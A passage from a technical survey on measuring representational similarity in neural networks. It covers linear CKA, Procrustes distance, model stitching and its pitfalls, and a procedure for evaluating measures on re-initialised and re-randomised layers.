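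In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared eight measures with the behaviour of 19 image models on 20 data sets. For each data set, they trained a linear classifier on a late layer of each model, usually the one before the output. They then checked whether models with similar layer outputs also gave similar answers and made similar mistakes.

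Similarity measured by Procrustes distance had an average correlation of 0.70 with similarity in behaviour, and linear CKA had 0.66. Linear regression (0.30) and CCA (0.22) had much lower correlations. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance were also among the best at separating trained models from untrained ones. This separation was measured with $d'$, the gap between the average scores of two groups relative to the spread within them. Procrustes distance had an average $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA.

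The behavioural measures also separated trained models from untrained ones well, but had trouble separating convolutional networks from transformers. Some of linear CKA's correlation of 0.66 could therefore come from the difference between trained and untrained models, just as separating the two resets can by itself produce a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Repeating the calculation on trained models alone would show how much of the correlation remains.

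Bo and colleagues used newly fitted classifiers, as Ding and colleagues did in their BERT experiment, whereas a reset test keeps the later layers fixed. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the way a system reads out its layer matters. They note that individual neurons become crucial if some models store useful information in only a few of them. A subnetwork would be hardest to register with linear CKA in that case.

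### Model stitching

Another approach tests directly whether one network can use another's layer output. Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of a second through a small trainable layer, the stitch, which is usually a linear map plus a constant. The experimenter freezes both networks and trains only the stitch. If the combined network is about as accurate as the second network, the two layers count as functionally similar.

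Successful stitching can mean very little. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, replaced the first network with clustered noise. They drew ten random vectors, one for each digit, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. With a trained stitch passing these copies to a digit classifier, the classifier labelled them at least as accurately as it labelled images. The copies contained no information about the shapes of digits, but the stitch only had to move each cluster to a place that the classifier already associated with the right label.

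In another experiment, the first network had learned to recognise plain patches of colour. Smith and colleagues stitched it into classifiers trained on greyscale digits, which scored 99.0% on their own task. The stitched networks labelled the colour patches with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that stitching can fail an even simpler check, which is whether each layer of a network is more similar to itself than to the network's other layers. Stitching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while linear CKA always did. They argue that a stitch trained for accuracy can produce values unlike any the second network normally receives, but that still lead it to the right answers.

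Their alternative, direct matching, fits the stitch to reproduce the second network's layer output as closely as possible, without using the labels. It also passed the self-similarity check every time. Between separately trained ResNet-18 networks, using the remaining error to identify the corresponding layer worked 92.5% of the time, close to linear CKA's 96.1%. Neither method did well on the transformers.

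*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to make stitching account for the input changes that don't affect each network. It attributes the misleading successes of ordinary stitching to the lack of this step. Stitching done this way was much less able to exploit cues that the original networks had never used.

The reset test measures whether the existing later layers can use a reset layer's output, while adding a trained stitch tests whether a linear map could make that output usable. Random ReLU neurons can preserve a lot of information about an image, and a stitch could rearrange it for the next layer, so stitching might restore much of the accuracy of a network with a re-randomised layer. Much higher accuracy with the stitch than without it would suggest that the reset had mostly left the information in a form the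 later layers couldn't use. If accuracy stayed low even with a stitch, the reset had probably destroyed information or made it too hard to extract.

### A procedure for choosing

Choosing a measure starts with naming the question. The question may be how similar two separately trained networks are, or it may be about a reset layer, where the aim is to tell re-initialisation from re-randomisation, find the critical layers or predict the accuracy that remains.

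The next step is to list the changes that the measure must ignore and those it must notice. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues advise that a measure should ignore exactly those changes after which we would still consider two layer outputs equivalent. Which changes qualify depends on the setting. For example, rotation is harmless when a new classifier will be fitted, but not in a word model designed so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

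For a reset layer, the measure should respond to reordered or rotated neurons, changes in their relative strength, and constant shifts. It can be mostly insensitive to overall scale, and it should be insensitive to changes that don't affect the next layer's output. For instance, the last layer of the MNIST network reduces 512 values to ten, so changes along 502 of the 512 directions in its input have no effect on its output.

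Then run both resets, together with a few controls whose effect on the network is known or easy to measure. Three useful ones alter a trained layer without resetting it:

| Control | Network's answers | Linear CKA | JS divergence | Activation disagreement | Activation disagreement in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the layer's neurons | change | 1 | high | high | high |
| Shuffle the neurons and reorder the next layer's weights to match | same | 1 | high | high | 0 |
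| Double the layer's weights and biases and halve the next layer's weights | same | 1 | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

Linear CKA does not detect the damage in the first control, and JS divergence and activation disagreement wrongly indicate damage in the second. Comparing the values that the next layer computes gives the right result in all three controls. Let $X$ be the layer's activations, $P$ the matrix that shuffles its neurons, and $W$ the next layer's weights. In the second control, the weights are reordered to match the shuffled neurons, so the next layer computes $(XP)(P^\top W)=XW$, the same values as before. In the first control, the weights are not reordered, so it computes $XPW$, which is generally different.

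The next layer's activation pattern is a promising candidate for registering subnetworks because it reflects how the network uses each neuron. However, moving the comparison towards the output makes a link with accuracy easier to find but less informative about the reset layer itself. Researchers would need to check that the measure works on actual resets before relying on it.

The experimenter should add versions of the layer that separate the effect of signs from that of closeness, and repeat the test at several widths with the unbiased estimator. A measure that distinguishes the two kinds of reset at 128 neurons but not at 2,048 may not be suitable for large models.

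Finally, a comparison of measures should report separation and prediction separately. To test separation, every network with a re-initialised layer is paired with every network in which the same layer was re-randomised. The result is the share of pairs in which the re-initialised layer scores as closer to the original, where chance is 50%. Prediction is the rank correlation between the measure and accuracy, computed separately for each layer and kind of reset.

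Finding critical layers means comparing different layers after the same kind of reset. The MNIST network is a poor test of whether a measure can do this, because its only critical layer is the first one, FC1, and a measure that always gave first layers low scores would appear to detect it. ResNets are a better test because their critical blocks occur at many depths.
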